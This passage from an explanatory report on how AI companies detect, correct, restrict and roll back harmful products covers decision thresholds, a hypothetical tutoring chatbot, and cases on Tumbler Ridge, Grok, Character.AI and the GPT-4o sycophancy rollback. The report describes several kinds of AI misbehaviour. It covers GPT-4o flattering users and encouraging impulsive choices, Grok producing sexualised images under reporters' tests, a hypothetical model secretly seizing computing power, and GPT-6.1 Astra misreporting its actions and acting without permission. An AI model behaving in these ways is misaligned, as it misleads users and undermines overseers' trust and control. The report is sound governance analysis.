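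*H* should include only the loss that the correction would prevent, minus whatever the correction costs when the harm is real. If turning memory off would prevent only half the harm, so that *H* fell to $450,000, the company would need a probability of about 18% that the harm is real to justify doing so. Directors don't have to put a price on a child's distress, which is uncomfortable, because they need only the ratio. They can estimate it by asking how many needless nine-week interruptions they would accept to avoid missing one that was needed.

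Estimating *p* is harder. Suppose staff thought before release that there was a 5% chance that memory would make pupils dependent, or odds of 1 to 19. The company then receives a pattern of complaints that is five times as likely if memory causes dependence as if it doesn't. The odds become 5 to 19, a probability of about 21%, and the company should act. If staff had started from 1%, the same complaints would have raised their estimate to only about 5%, and they would have left memory on.

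The answer therefore depends partly on a guess, but people can still use the rule to find out whether they disagree about the evidence, the harm or the downsides of correction.

### Waiting for more evidence

The rule compares only acting and doing nothing, but a company can also investigate first. Suppose *p* is 20% and the $900,000 of harm would build up evenly over nine weeks. Turning memory off now for the whole period has an expected loss of $80,000. A one-week investigation that was certain to find the answer would be clearly better, because the harm risked during that week has an expected loss of only $20,000. If the investigation took more than four weeks, acting at once would be better.

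However, real investigations often end without an answer, and the company has then accepted a week's harm for nothing. It can usually do better by turning memory off while it investigates. A one-week pause has an expected loss of about $9,000, assuming that the cost of doing without memory also builds up evenly and that engineers can turn memory off and on again without breaking anything.

Pupils bear most of the loss while the company waits, but the company bears much of the cost of acting. Suppose only a tenth of the harm reaches the company, through lawsuits and lost customers. If it counted only its own losses, it would put *H* at $90,000 and would not act until *p* reached 53%, instead of 10%. Directors should therefore ask whose losses the calculation includes. They should also require an end date for every decision to wait, because otherwise the company may keep waiting without anyone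 having decided to.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed two members of her family at home and six people at a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described how the company handled the account in a letter to Canada's AI minister 16 days after the shooting. According to the letter, an automated system detected the account, and human reviewers considered whether it broke OpenAI's rules and whether to refer it to the police. They did not refer it because OpenAI did not find "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold. OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing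 of an attack, and it would have referred the account under the new criteria. O'Leary also disclosed that the user had opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the user's name became public.

About a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to alert the authorities, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town* (2026). The Decoder, summarising the same report, adds that the user had described scenarios involving gun violence and that management decided against telling the police. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, apologised in April for not alerting them.

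The lawsuits go further, alleging that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended contacting the Canadian police, but were overruled. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that one complaint blames the decision on Chris Lehane, whose team handles public relations and policy, or on someone who reported to him, and alleges that Altman ratified it. The complaint makes this claim "on information and belief", meaning that the plaintiff believes it but cannot yet prove it.

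Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the decision and said that the investigators report to Kwon himself. He did not say who made the decision in the remarks Bond quotes. The plaintiffs also dispute that the ban was real, alleging, according to Futurism, that OpenAI told banned users how to open a new account. O'Leary's letter describes a system for catching banned users who return, but that system failed to catch this one.

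OpenAI says that it had a threshold and followed it, and that it later decided the threshold was wrong. Part of the problem was that the threshold required an attack to be imminent. In the decision rule, the timing of a harm matters mainly because a distant harm leaves time to gather evidence. Waiting had little value here, because OpenAI could learn nothing more from the account after banning it and did not notice the user's new account. A company that is about to ban someone for violence should ask how likely an attack is at any point in the future, since this may be its last chance to look at the evidence.

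According to the letter, OpenAI worked with experts on its criteria "several months" earlier, so the revision had probably begun before the shooting. O'Leary does not say whether anyone reviewed the accounts banned under the old criteria. Any company that lowers a threshold should review its earlier cases, starting with the most serious.

None of this shows that a referral would have prevented the deaths. The police might have visited and found no grounds to act. But the possible benefit was still very large, and OpenAI now thinks it should have made a referral.

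### The case against a lower threshold

Lowering the threshold would also bring more innocent people to the attention of the police. Suppose that reviewers are worried about 1,000 users, one of whom will attack somebody. If the company reports them all, 999 people who would have hurt nobody may have to explain their private conversations to an officer. Reporting them could still satisfy the decision rule, because *H* is so large when lives are at stake that almost any suspicion is enough.

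Police with 1,000 reports will also read each one less carefully than police with ten, so they may miss the one that matters. Mike Zajko, a sociologist, told BetaKit that the police lack the expertise to evaluate much of what people tell chatbots, including messages from people with mental health problems. OpenAI warned that "overenforcement" can distress young people and their families. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), an article that favours a reporting law, accepts that a police visit could still startle someone and make the situation dangerous, and recommends that experts screen cases first.

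Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, objects that a duty to report worrying conversations with chatbots would presumably extend to emails, text messages and stored documents. He wants AI companies to publish their standards and the number of referrals they make each year, and he would judge OpenAI by whether it followed a proper process. Publication would help a great deal, since Canada's AI minister had to summon executives to find out what the rules were. But a company can follow its process and still use a badly chosen threshold for referrals, as OpenAI's own account suggests it did.

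Edelson, the law firm representing many of the victims, asks in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* whether OpenAI's policy weighed the danger of not reporting as well as the danger of reporting too much. The firm has a stake in the answer, but the question is a good one, because a reporting threshold that reflects only the harm of false accusations will be too high.

Companies also have options between banning an account and calling the police. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that trained staff review what automated systems flag, a smaller number of cases get a deeper investigation, and the company notifies the police of imminent and credible risks. In rare cases of acute distress, it may notify parents who have linked their account to their teenager's, without showing them the conversations. A deeper investigation by a clinician does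 much less harm to an innocent user than a police visit, so a company can begin one on much weaker evidence.

### The lawsuits so far

The parents of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old whom the attacker shot three times, filed a claim in British Columbia in March, according to The Associated Press' *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026). Seven suits followed in a federal court in San Francisco in April, and 30 more on 2 September. The province's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the September suits because it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province sued later that month.

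OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia. In November it asked the judge to dismiss all 41 (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). It argues that it had no duty to warn the police and that the US Constitution protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books. One plaintiff, Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on a California rule that psychotherapists must protect people their patients threaten. He argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

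On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered most of the attacker's ChatGPT conversations to be released on 8 December, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Those about weapons and explosives stay sealed for now. As of 5 December, she had apparently not ruled on the request for dismissal. No court has yet decided whether OpenAI had to tell the police, or whether anybody overruled its investigators.

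### Who may order what

Much of the dispute is about who had the authority to decide. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes a small team of reviewers who could ban accounts, but it is less clear about who had the final say on calling the police. Decision rights are written rules about which person may order which action. The tutoring company's might look like this:

| Who | May order alone | Must tell |
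|---|---|---|
| Engineer on duty | Turning off memory, or stopping a rollout from widening | Head of child safety within an hour, chair within a day |
| Head of child safety | Limiting a feature by age or use, or taking the tutor offline if children are in danger | Chief executive within an hour, chair within a day |
| Chief executive | Withdrawing a feature, or taking the tutor offline for any other reason | Full board within a day |
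| Board | Ending the product, or keeping a feature off against the chief executive's wishes | Managers at once, so that they can carry it out |

Each person may also order anything in the rows above their own, and each needs a deputy to act for them when they are asleep or on a flight. The board's row matters because a power to delay releases, such as the one OpenAI's safety committee has, may not include the power to stop a product already in use.

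An urgent report should state what happened, how many people it may have affected, what staff have done and what they still don't know. Minor faults, such as wrong dates in history homework, can wait for the monthly figures, because directors will soon stop reading carefully if every fault is reported as an emergency. If anyone overrules a recommendation to act on a serious danger, the chair should hear within a day. The person who made the recommendation should describe it in their own words, and the person who rejected it should sign a statement of their reasons. If OpenAI has a record like this from June 2025, it could settle much of the argument about who decided.

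### Why stopping should be easier than restarting

Each extra approval required makes a correction less likely. Suppose that three managers must agree to turn memory off, and that each would recognise a real danger 80% of the time. If they judge independently, all three agree only 51% of the time, so the company leaves a dangerous feature running almost half the time. Requiring more approvals is safer when the decision is whether to restart the feature. If each manager would wrongly approve a dangerous restart 20% of the time, requiring all three to approve reduces that to less than 1%. Managers who discuss the case together will tend to make the same mistakes, so the real benefit is smaller.

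The person who stops a feature has less time and worse information than the people who restart it. The tutoring company already lets one engineer turn memory off, but it could require her, the head of child safety and the chief executive to agree before anyone turns it back on. They would need to know what went wrong and see that the repair works on a copy of the product. After a serious injury, the board should also approve the restart.

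If the threshold is 10%, an engineer who stops the chatbot on evidence that only just meets it will be wrong nine times in ten. The board accepted this error rate when it chose the threshold, so managers should not punish her for these mistakes. If stops become so frequent that teachers no longer plan lessons around the chatbot, the board has underestimated *C* and should raise the threshold.

Some actions that look cautious are hard to undo. Nobody can take back a police visit, so the tutoring company should normally have both the head of child safety and a clinician from outside the product team approve a referral to the police. Either may call the police without the other's approval if someone's life is in immediate danger.

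### Preserving evidence in the first hours

Turning memory off may protect pupils but also destroy the evidence of what went wrong. Engineers who hurry to repair a fault can overwrite the version that caused it. The off switch should therefore automatically save a copy of this evidence, so that the engineer on duty can protect pupils without losing it.

For a fault such as the chatbot quoting a deleted remark, that copy needs:

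- the full conversation, with times
- what the chatbot's memory held about the pupil at that moment
- the version of the model, its instructions and the settings of any classifiers
- a log of what staff changed after the first report, and who changed it.

The company should also suspend its 30-day deletion rule for the affected accounts and keep the messages in which staff discussed the incident. Somebody outside the product team should hold a read-only copy of these records. The people who built the memory feature understand the records best, but they also have the most reason to find an innocent explanation. Engineers can then try to reproduce the fault on a separate copy.

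The engineers' first report should separate what they saw from what they think it means. For example, they should record "The reply quoted a remark that the pupil had deleted at 18:04" as an observation and "The server was slow" as one possible explanation, listed beside others, such as a summary that survived the deletion. If the engineers disagree, the report should include both views.

Preserving this evidence means keeping a remark that a pupil tried to delete. The company should preserve only the accounts it needs, limit who can open them and set a date for reviewing whether to keep them. It should also tell the pupil that the remark has been kept, since the pupil would otherwise probably assume it was gone.

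## Restricting, repairing or withdrawing a product

When the engineer on duty turns off memory, she protects pupils whose deleted remarks the chatbot might repeat, but she also takes a useful feature away from everyone else. That is reasonable for one night, but for a longer period the company needs a correction more closely targeted at the harm.

### The range of corrections

O'Brien and colleagues divide corrections into five groups. A developer can restrict who uses a product, how often they use it, what it can do or what they may use it for, or it can shut the product down. O'Brien and colleagues wrote with catastrophes in mind, such as a model that helps someone design a pathogen, but the same corrections work on everyday harms if the developer still controls access to the model.

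Their list includes retraining only as a way to remove a dangerous capability, and a moratorium only on bringing back a model the developer has shut down. Developers can also retrain a model to improve its behaviour more generally, change the written instructions it receives with every conversation, warn users, check their ages, or hold back the next release. The speeds below are rough and assume the developer runs the model on its own computers.

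| Correction | Speed | Reach | How people get round it | Cost to harmless users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or restrict some users | Minutes | People the company has identified | Open a new account | People banned by mistake lose access |
| Limit how often people use it | Minutes | Everyone, or a chosen group | Use several accounts | Heavy users get cut off |
| Filter answers or switch off a feature | Minutes if a switch exists, otherwise days or weeks | Every route on which engineers make the change | Reword the request or find another route | They lose the feature, or the filter blocks innocent requests |
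| Forbid a purpose | A day to announce, longer to enforce | Customers who obey or whom the company checks | Hide the purpose | Careful customers lose a legitimate use |
| Shut the product down | Minutes to hours | Everyone | Switch to a rival product | Everyone loses the product |
| Change the model's instructions | Hours | Every conversation that uses them | Reword the request or keep pressing | Some answers become too cautious |
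| Retrain the model | Weeks or more | Everyone who uses the new version | Reword the request | Other behaviour may change too |
| Warn users | Hours | People who read the warning | Ignore it | A brief interruption |
| Check ages | Weeks | People the check classifies correctly | Borrow an adult's account | They give up some privacy, and some adults fail the check |
| Hold back the next release | At once | Future users only | Keep using the current version | They wait for improvements |

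A ban works only on people the company has noticed and can recognise again. OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker, who then opened a second account. An allowlist instead cuts off everyone except approved users, which could keep a hospital's service running during an investigation. This isn't always safe: in one of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical cases, the company removes the model for everyone because attackers could break into the approved accounts.

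Limits on frequency suit harm that builds up with use. If the tutoring chatbot stopped after an hour each evening, a lonely pupil would have less opportunity to depend on it. The limit would not stop a bully who needs only one answer, and it would cut off a pupil revising the night before an exam.

Giving a model new instructions is often the quickest repair, since engineers may need to write only one sentence. For example, they could tell the tutoring model never to raise a pupil's feelings first. It would probably then send fewer evening reminders about feeling stupid at school, but it might also stop asking whether a pupil who mentioned self-harm yesterday is safe today. Retraining can change a model's behaviour more thoroughly. However, O'Brien and colleagues caution that training on human feedback steers a model away from dangerous answers without removing its ability to produce them,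 so a differently worded request may still get one.

Holding back a release protects people who would have used the new version, but not those whom an existing product is harming. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. A pause like this gives staff time to fix weaknesses before they carry over to a more capable model.

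Developers can also combine corrections and loosen them in stages. The tutoring company could turn memory off for everyone on Saturday, restore it on Monday for pupils who have never deleted anything, and keep it off for the rest until engineers have repaired the delete function.

### Preparation, monitoring, execution and follow-up

O'Brien and colleagues borrow a four-stage process from cybersecurity. In the preparation stage, a company identifies possible harms, sets thresholds and decides who may act, as the tutoring company's board has done. It also agrees with customers on a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or a person. Its contracts should let it interrupt service in an emergency without penalty, because otherwise it might restore a dangerous product early to avoid paying.

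During monitoring, staff separate real incidents from false alarms and pass the serious ones to someone with the authority to respond. When a harm spreads faster than people can react, software can make the correction. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a model that secretly takes over other users' requests to get more computing power. About 15% of its answers suddenly have nothing to do with the question. An automatic rule cuts off everyone except essential customers once the share of unsatisfactory answers passes 3%. The staff on duty then find that essential customers are getting irrelevant answers too. The chief executive is asleep, so the team leader shuts the model down under a rule written in advance.

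Execution involves containment, which stops the harm from spreading, and remediation, which repairs its cause. For the tutoring chatbot, the company would contain the harm by turning off memory, then repair the cause by making the delete button also erase the chatbot's summaries. If the company stops at containment, it must leave memory off permanently or turn it back on with the fault still there. Remediation takes longer because engineers have to test that the repair works and has not broken something else.

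During follow-up, the company decides whether to restore the product, tells customers what happened, compensates them and investigates why its planning failed. O'Brien and colleagues want outside testers to check repairs to any model capable of causing a catastrophe, and they accept that some models should never be restored.

### How companies respond in practice

In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) studied responses to AI incidents, using 9,705 entries from three public databases and one news article for each entry. The AI model GPT-5-mini listed the responses reported in each article, then gave each list up to five labels from a set of 32. It found no response to an AI incident in 29% of the articles. The ranges below show how the three databases differed across the remaining 6,893 entries, and one incident can count in several rows.

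| Reported response | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| Legal or regulatory action, including lawsuits | 33.5–44.6% |
| Investigation of the incident | 30.1–42.8% |
| Restriction of the product or its use | 19.5–25.2% |
| Payments and market measures, such as compensation or removal from an app store | 12.6–15.8% |
| Training, extra staff or support for those affected | 10.8–16.5% |
| Denial or avoidance | 3.3–4.4% |

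Two people independently labelled 300 of the entries, and each person's labels matched the model's more closely than they matched the other person's. The model's labels are therefore about as consistent as human ones, though some are wrong. For example, the model recorded a restriction for an article about ChatGPT's false claim that a Norwegian man had killed two of his sons, because the article also mentioned that Apple had suspended an unrelated news tool.

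The percentages cannot show which responses worked, because Popchanovska and colleagues recorded what articles reported and did not track the harm afterwards. Some articles also report promises as though companies had already kept them. The technology site CNET told its staff in January 2023 that it would stop using AI to write articles, but by February it was reportedly preparing to start again.

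News coverage also distorts the shares. Lawsuits are public but an engineer's repair usually isn't, so legal action probably looks more common than it is. Denial probably looks rarer than it is, because the news seldom covers a company that stays silent. Even complete records would be hard to interpret, since worse incidents tend to bring stronger responses. If withdrawn products had hurt more people than products with a new warning label, that would not show that warnings work better.

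### Grok's image editing

X made several corrections to Grok within two weeks, but much of the harm remained. On 3 January 2026 the company warned that people who used the chatbot to make illegal images could lose their accounts and face legal consequences. It announced no change to the product, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026). *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported the same day that Grok's own account had admitted "lapses in safeguards", though a post from a chatbot's account is weak evidence of what its makers plan to do.

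On 9 January X limited image generation and editing through that account to paying subscribers. In theory, payment details would make abusers easier to identify, but Henry Ajder, an expert on deepfakes, told Fortune (2026) that people could give false details and use temporary payment methods. Even accurate details would help identify an abuser only after they had made the image. PiunikaWeb (2026) noted that people who did not pay could still edit images in Grok's separate app and on its website.

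According to DW, X announced technical measures on 14 January to stop Grok's account from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers, and to block some image generation by location. Gizmodo reported that the rules still differed depending on whether users tagged Grok's account in a post or opened the Grok tab on X. Elon Musk, who owns X, had blamed lapses on "adversarial hacking". He had also challenged users to break Grok's image moderation, and Huo reported for the American broadcaster NPR that several quickly did.

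Nine reporters then tested Grok for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). They uploaded photos of themselves in ordinary clothes and asked Grok to undress them or put them in provocative poses. In the first round, which dev.ua dates to 14–16 January, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had told Grok that the person pictured was vulnerable or would be humiliated by the images. In a later round, Grok produced sexualised images for 29 of 43 prompts, according to the security company Malwarebytes.

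The success rate fell from 82% to 67%, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. The first round also began on the day of the announcement, so there is no clean measurement from before the restriction. The tests do show that much abuse was still possible. Products from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same prompts, so X could not reasonably blame the limits of the technology.

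The restriction reduced the number of sexualised images from Grok's public account, which was no longer producing "the same flood" of them, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. This matters to a woman whose colleagues might otherwise see a fake nude posted directly beneath her photograph. But anyone who makes an image privately can still publish it.

Other evidence is harder to interpret. Desmarais (2026) reported that a think tank found nudity or sexual activity in most of the Grok output it analysed in mid-January. Grok had a "spicy mode" for adult content, so some of those images may not have shown real people.

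Partial corrections can also lead people to switch to another route. Suppose that pupils use the tutoring chatbot to write 100 cruel messages about classmates each week, 80 on the company's website and 20 in schools' own apps. A filter on the website stops 90% of the messages there, which leaves 8 on the website and 28 in total. If pupils then use a school's app to write half of the 72 messages that the filter stopped, the total rises to 64. The company would see a 90% fall on its website, but the total would have fallen by only 36%.

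On 14 October Ofcom narrowed its open investigation to X's duties on illegal content. The European Commission was still investigating in early December, according to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*.

### Character.AI and users under 18

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. In the meantime, it limited their chats to two hours a day and lowered the limit as the date approached.

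Before this decision, the evidence was mainly individual cases. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother sued the company that October, and other families later sued too. Character.AI first tried narrower corrections. According to Popchanovska and colleagues, it reported recruiting leaders for trust and safety and for content policy, and more safety engineers. It later introduced a separate model for teenagers.

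These cases gave the company good reason to worry, but they could not show how often its characters made a troubled child's condition worse. When it announced the ban, Character.AI cited questions from regulators and the press, including whether open-ended chat might affect teenagers even if its content filters worked perfectly. If the concern is open-ended chat itself, a better filter won't help, and removing the chat makes more sense.

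Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors thirteen months after the first lawsuit but only 27 days after announcing the change, so most of the delay came before the company decided to act. A daily time limit has little effect on most users, so the company could have justified one on much weaker evidence than a ban required.

The ban also depends on knowing who is under 18. Character.AI said it would combine its own age-estimation software with outside tools. Suppose such a system covers a million users, including 100,000 minors, and identifies 90% of the minors but mistakes 5% of the adults for minors. It would restrict 90,000 minors and 45,000 adults, so a third of the people it restricted would be adults. The other 10,000 minors would remain unrestricted. Adults need a way to appeal, but if appealing is too easy, teenagers will use it to get around the ban.

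Character.AI replaced open-ended chat for teenagers with interactive stories. In January 2026, the company and Google agreed to settle lawsuits by several families. Neither the change nor the settlement shows whether fewer children came to harm. To find out, researchers would need to follow teenagers who lost access to open-ended chat, including those who moved to another chatbot with weaker protections.

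### Checking that a correction worked

Engineers should start by repeating the test that first showed the harm. For the tutoring chatbot's deletion fault, they would use the settings saved on the day of the incident and have a test account delete a remark, then ask about it. One clean answer proves little because a model's answers vary. If the fault used to appear in one attempt out of ten, an unrepaired chatbot would pass a single retest 90% of the time, but it would pass 30 in a row only about 4% of the time.

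They should then try every other route to the same product, including the phone app and its old versions, other languages and the schools' own apps. Testers from outside the team are more likely to find a route that the engineers forgot. While examining X, Ofcom found that accounts without a verified age could still see some age-restricted pornography under certain conditions. The fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok, and X fixed it after Ofcom raised it.

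The company also has to measure the harm again later, but a fall immediately after the correction may not mean the correction worked. Suppose that complaints about emotional dependence average 30 a week and vary by chance between 20 and 40. Managers are most likely to act in a week with 40 complaints, and the next week's total will probably be closer to 30 whatever they do. Complaints may also fall because unhappy families have left. The company should therefore compare harm per user over several weeks before and after the change. For a minor harm, it could first try the repair in a randomly chosen half of its schools and compare the two halves. It would be wrong to leave half of the pupils exposed to a serious danger just to get a better measurement.

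A later update can bring back an old fault, so every new version should also have to pass the deletion test.

A review of causes should explain why the harm happened and why the company's planning did not prevent it. Otherwise, the company may miss the next fault in the same way. The tutoring chatbot's fault might be explained by a summary that remained after the original remark was deleted. The review should also explain why the company released the update when its own analysis had listed this exact failure. Perhaps nobody was responsible for the repair, or the test checked only the original remark.

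Grok's case shows why such a review may need to go back to a company's earlier decisions about risk assessment, staffing and safeguards, which a review of the image filter alone would miss. X had produced three annual reports on the risks of its service, and Vergnolle found that none of them assessed Grok. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites press reports, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. She argues that the company removed safeguards or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. She is a critic, and the Commission has not reached its own conclusion.

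Repairing a product does not make amends to people it has already harmed. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. According to Popchanovska and colleagues, the airline promised to update the chatbot but refused him the refund. A tribunal in British Columbia later ordered it to pay him about C$812. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to work out the cost of refunds before release, so that the expense does not discourage them from correcting a product.

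Refunds go to customers, so they do nothing for third parties. Vergnolle estimates that Grok generated at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images, and a filter on new images removes none of them. *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that an investigation in June found such deepfakes still hosted on Grok's platform. To make amends to the people in these pictures, the company would have to find and delete the copies it controls, ask other sites to remove theirs, and give victims a contact who can act the same day. The tutoring company would owe something similar to a girl whose classmate read her private remarks. She may never have complained, so the company would have to use its access records to find her and ask what help she wants before it contacts her school or her parents.

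## Going back to an earlier version

Most of the corrections in the tutoring company's plans alter the version pupils are using, but a rollback replaces it with an earlier one. Its main advantage is that engineers can act before they know what went wrong. If harmful conversations triple after Thursday's update, they can restore Wednesday's version and look for the cause afterwards.

A version here means everything that shapes the chatbot's answers: the model, its written instructions, its filters, and any tools it can use, such as a calculator or web search. Engineers who restore only the old model may end up with a combination that nobody has tested.

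### What must exist beforehand

The tutoring company can go back to an earlier version only if it has stored a complete copy. *AI Application Operations* (Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues, 2026), a framework based on workshops with Swedish companies and public agencies, recommends keeping numbered versions of data so that engineers can reproduce the conditions in which they trained and ran a model. The company should also keep numbered versions of its instructions and filters, because an engineer can overwrite them in a minute without keeping the old text.

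Going back to an earlier version also requires spare computers, because both versions have to run while users move from one to the other. If the company has already given the old version's machines to another project, it cannot restore that version for 2 million people.

User data is harder to deal with. The chatbot's earlier version has no memory, so it does not use the notes the new version writes about each pupil. The company should decide before release whether a rollback would delete those notes or keep them for a repaired version. It should also check that the old version never receives them. If the phone app kept attaching notes to each message, the old model might treat "cries when she gets fractions wrong" as something the pupil had just typed.

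Finally, a named person must have the authority to order a rollback, and engineers must have rehearsed and timed it. The company's decision rights let the engineer on duty turn off memory, but they do not yet cover replacing the whole version. If an update raises harmful conversations from 100 to 300 a week, about 29 extra ones occur each day until it is rolled back. If the rollback takes four hours, only about 5 occur.

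### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then reversed an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. As well as flattering users, it confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account.

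To update a model, OpenAI first trains it on examples of good answers written by people or by other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The model's behaviour depends on how much weight each signal gets.

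The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal, combined with changes involving memory and fresher data, weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Those changes had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately.

The automated tests before release mostly went well. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing their reactions with other people's. The test users seemed to like it. They were also more likely to come back every day, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. But OpenAI's release process had no test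 for sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users.

Some expert testers, who chat with each new model to judge how it behaves, said that this one felt slightly off. OpenAI maintains that the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss that problem. In either case, managers chose to rely on good figures over a vague warning.

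OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users soon complained, and some made fun of the model. It told one user that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business. By Sunday the company had decided to reverse the update. Late that night, engineers changed the model's written instructions as a quick way to reduce the flattery. On Monday they started the rollback, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025) reported that on Tuesday free users had the earlier version back but paying subscribers were still waiting.

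The rollback was fairly quick. OpenAI had taken about three days to notice the problem and make its first correction, and it could have avoided the problem altogether by listening to its testers. Willison (2025), a software developer, compared the company's account to a good engineering report on an outage, but thought its biggest mistake was giving automated tests and A/B results more weight than the testers' judgment. This seems right, because nobody urgently needed a new personality for ChatGPT, and delaying it by two weeks to write a test for flattery would have done little harm.

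### What OpenAI changed, and whether it lasted

OpenAI promised that problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, could now block a launch even if the metrics looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, sometimes let volunteers try new versions early, and announce even small updates.

OpenAI has since blocked at least one launch over a model's behaviour. In September 2026 it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was not always honest about what it had done and sometimes carried out tasks without asking permission. Deception was on OpenAI's 2025 list, so the company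 kept its promise in this case. Outsiders cannot tell how often it has released a model despite similar doubts.

Commercial pressure has continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Daily return visits were one of the measures on which the flattering update had done well.

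OpenAI's models became somewhat less sycophantic. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had another AI model play users with delusions or conspiracy theories, and research assistants pasted its messages into ChatGPT. Over 20-turn conversations, GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour as GPT-5, which replaced it as the default in August 2025. GPT-5 still flattered the user almost once per reply. The study covered only 14 conversations with each model in ChatGPT itself, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

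Kirgis and colleagues also tested GPT-5 through the API that OpenAI provides for other companies' software. In August 2025 the model showed about ten times as much bad behaviour as good. By October it showed much more good behaviour than bad, although its name had not changed. If the model behind a name can change this much, a business customer that wants an earlier version back may not know which one to ask for.

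Changing a model's instructions, as OpenAI did that Sunday night, works better as a temporary measure than as a lasting fix. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested eight widely used models on 500 scenarios in which a simulated user kept pressing for agreement. The models tended to give in, but became cold and dismissive when instructed to put accuracy first. A tutor that teaches algebra correctly but dismisses a crying child's feelings is still unsafe.

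Sycophancy may do less damage to everyday decisions than many people expect. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make choices such as how to invest and share money. The chatbot they talked to was clearly sycophantic, yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together afterwards. The researchers also compared 102 other models from 17 companies and found no trend towards more sycophancy. These results are reassuring about ordinary choices, but they provide little evidence about people who are becoming ill.

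### Staged rollout

The GPT-4o update went from its first users to everyone in about a day. A staged rollout, like the one the tutoring company's board asked for, makes a rollback easier because if something goes wrong early, engineers have few people to move back, and the old version is still running for everyone else. Jönsson and colleagues recommend setting the threshold for each stage in advance but treating it as provisional until the product is in real use.

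A small rollout harms fewer people, but it also produces less evidence. Suppose an update to the tutoring chatbot triples the rate of a harm from 1 to 3 cases per 100,000 conversations. The company gives the update to 1% of users for a week, and they have 100,000 conversations in that time. The company would expect one case if the update changed nothing, and three if it tripled the rate.

The actual number will vary by chance. When cases are rare and independent of each other, the Poisson formula gives the probability of seeing exactly *k* of them when the company expects λ:

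P(*k*) = λᵏ × e^(−λ) / *k*!

With λ = 3, the chances of zero, one, two and three cases are 5.0%, 14.9%, 22.4% and 22.4%. They add up to about 65%. An alarm set at four cases would therefore detect the tripled harm only about 35% of the time. With λ = 1, the chance of four or more cases is about 2%, which is how often a harmless update would set off the alarm. The same calculation for larger rollouts gives these results:

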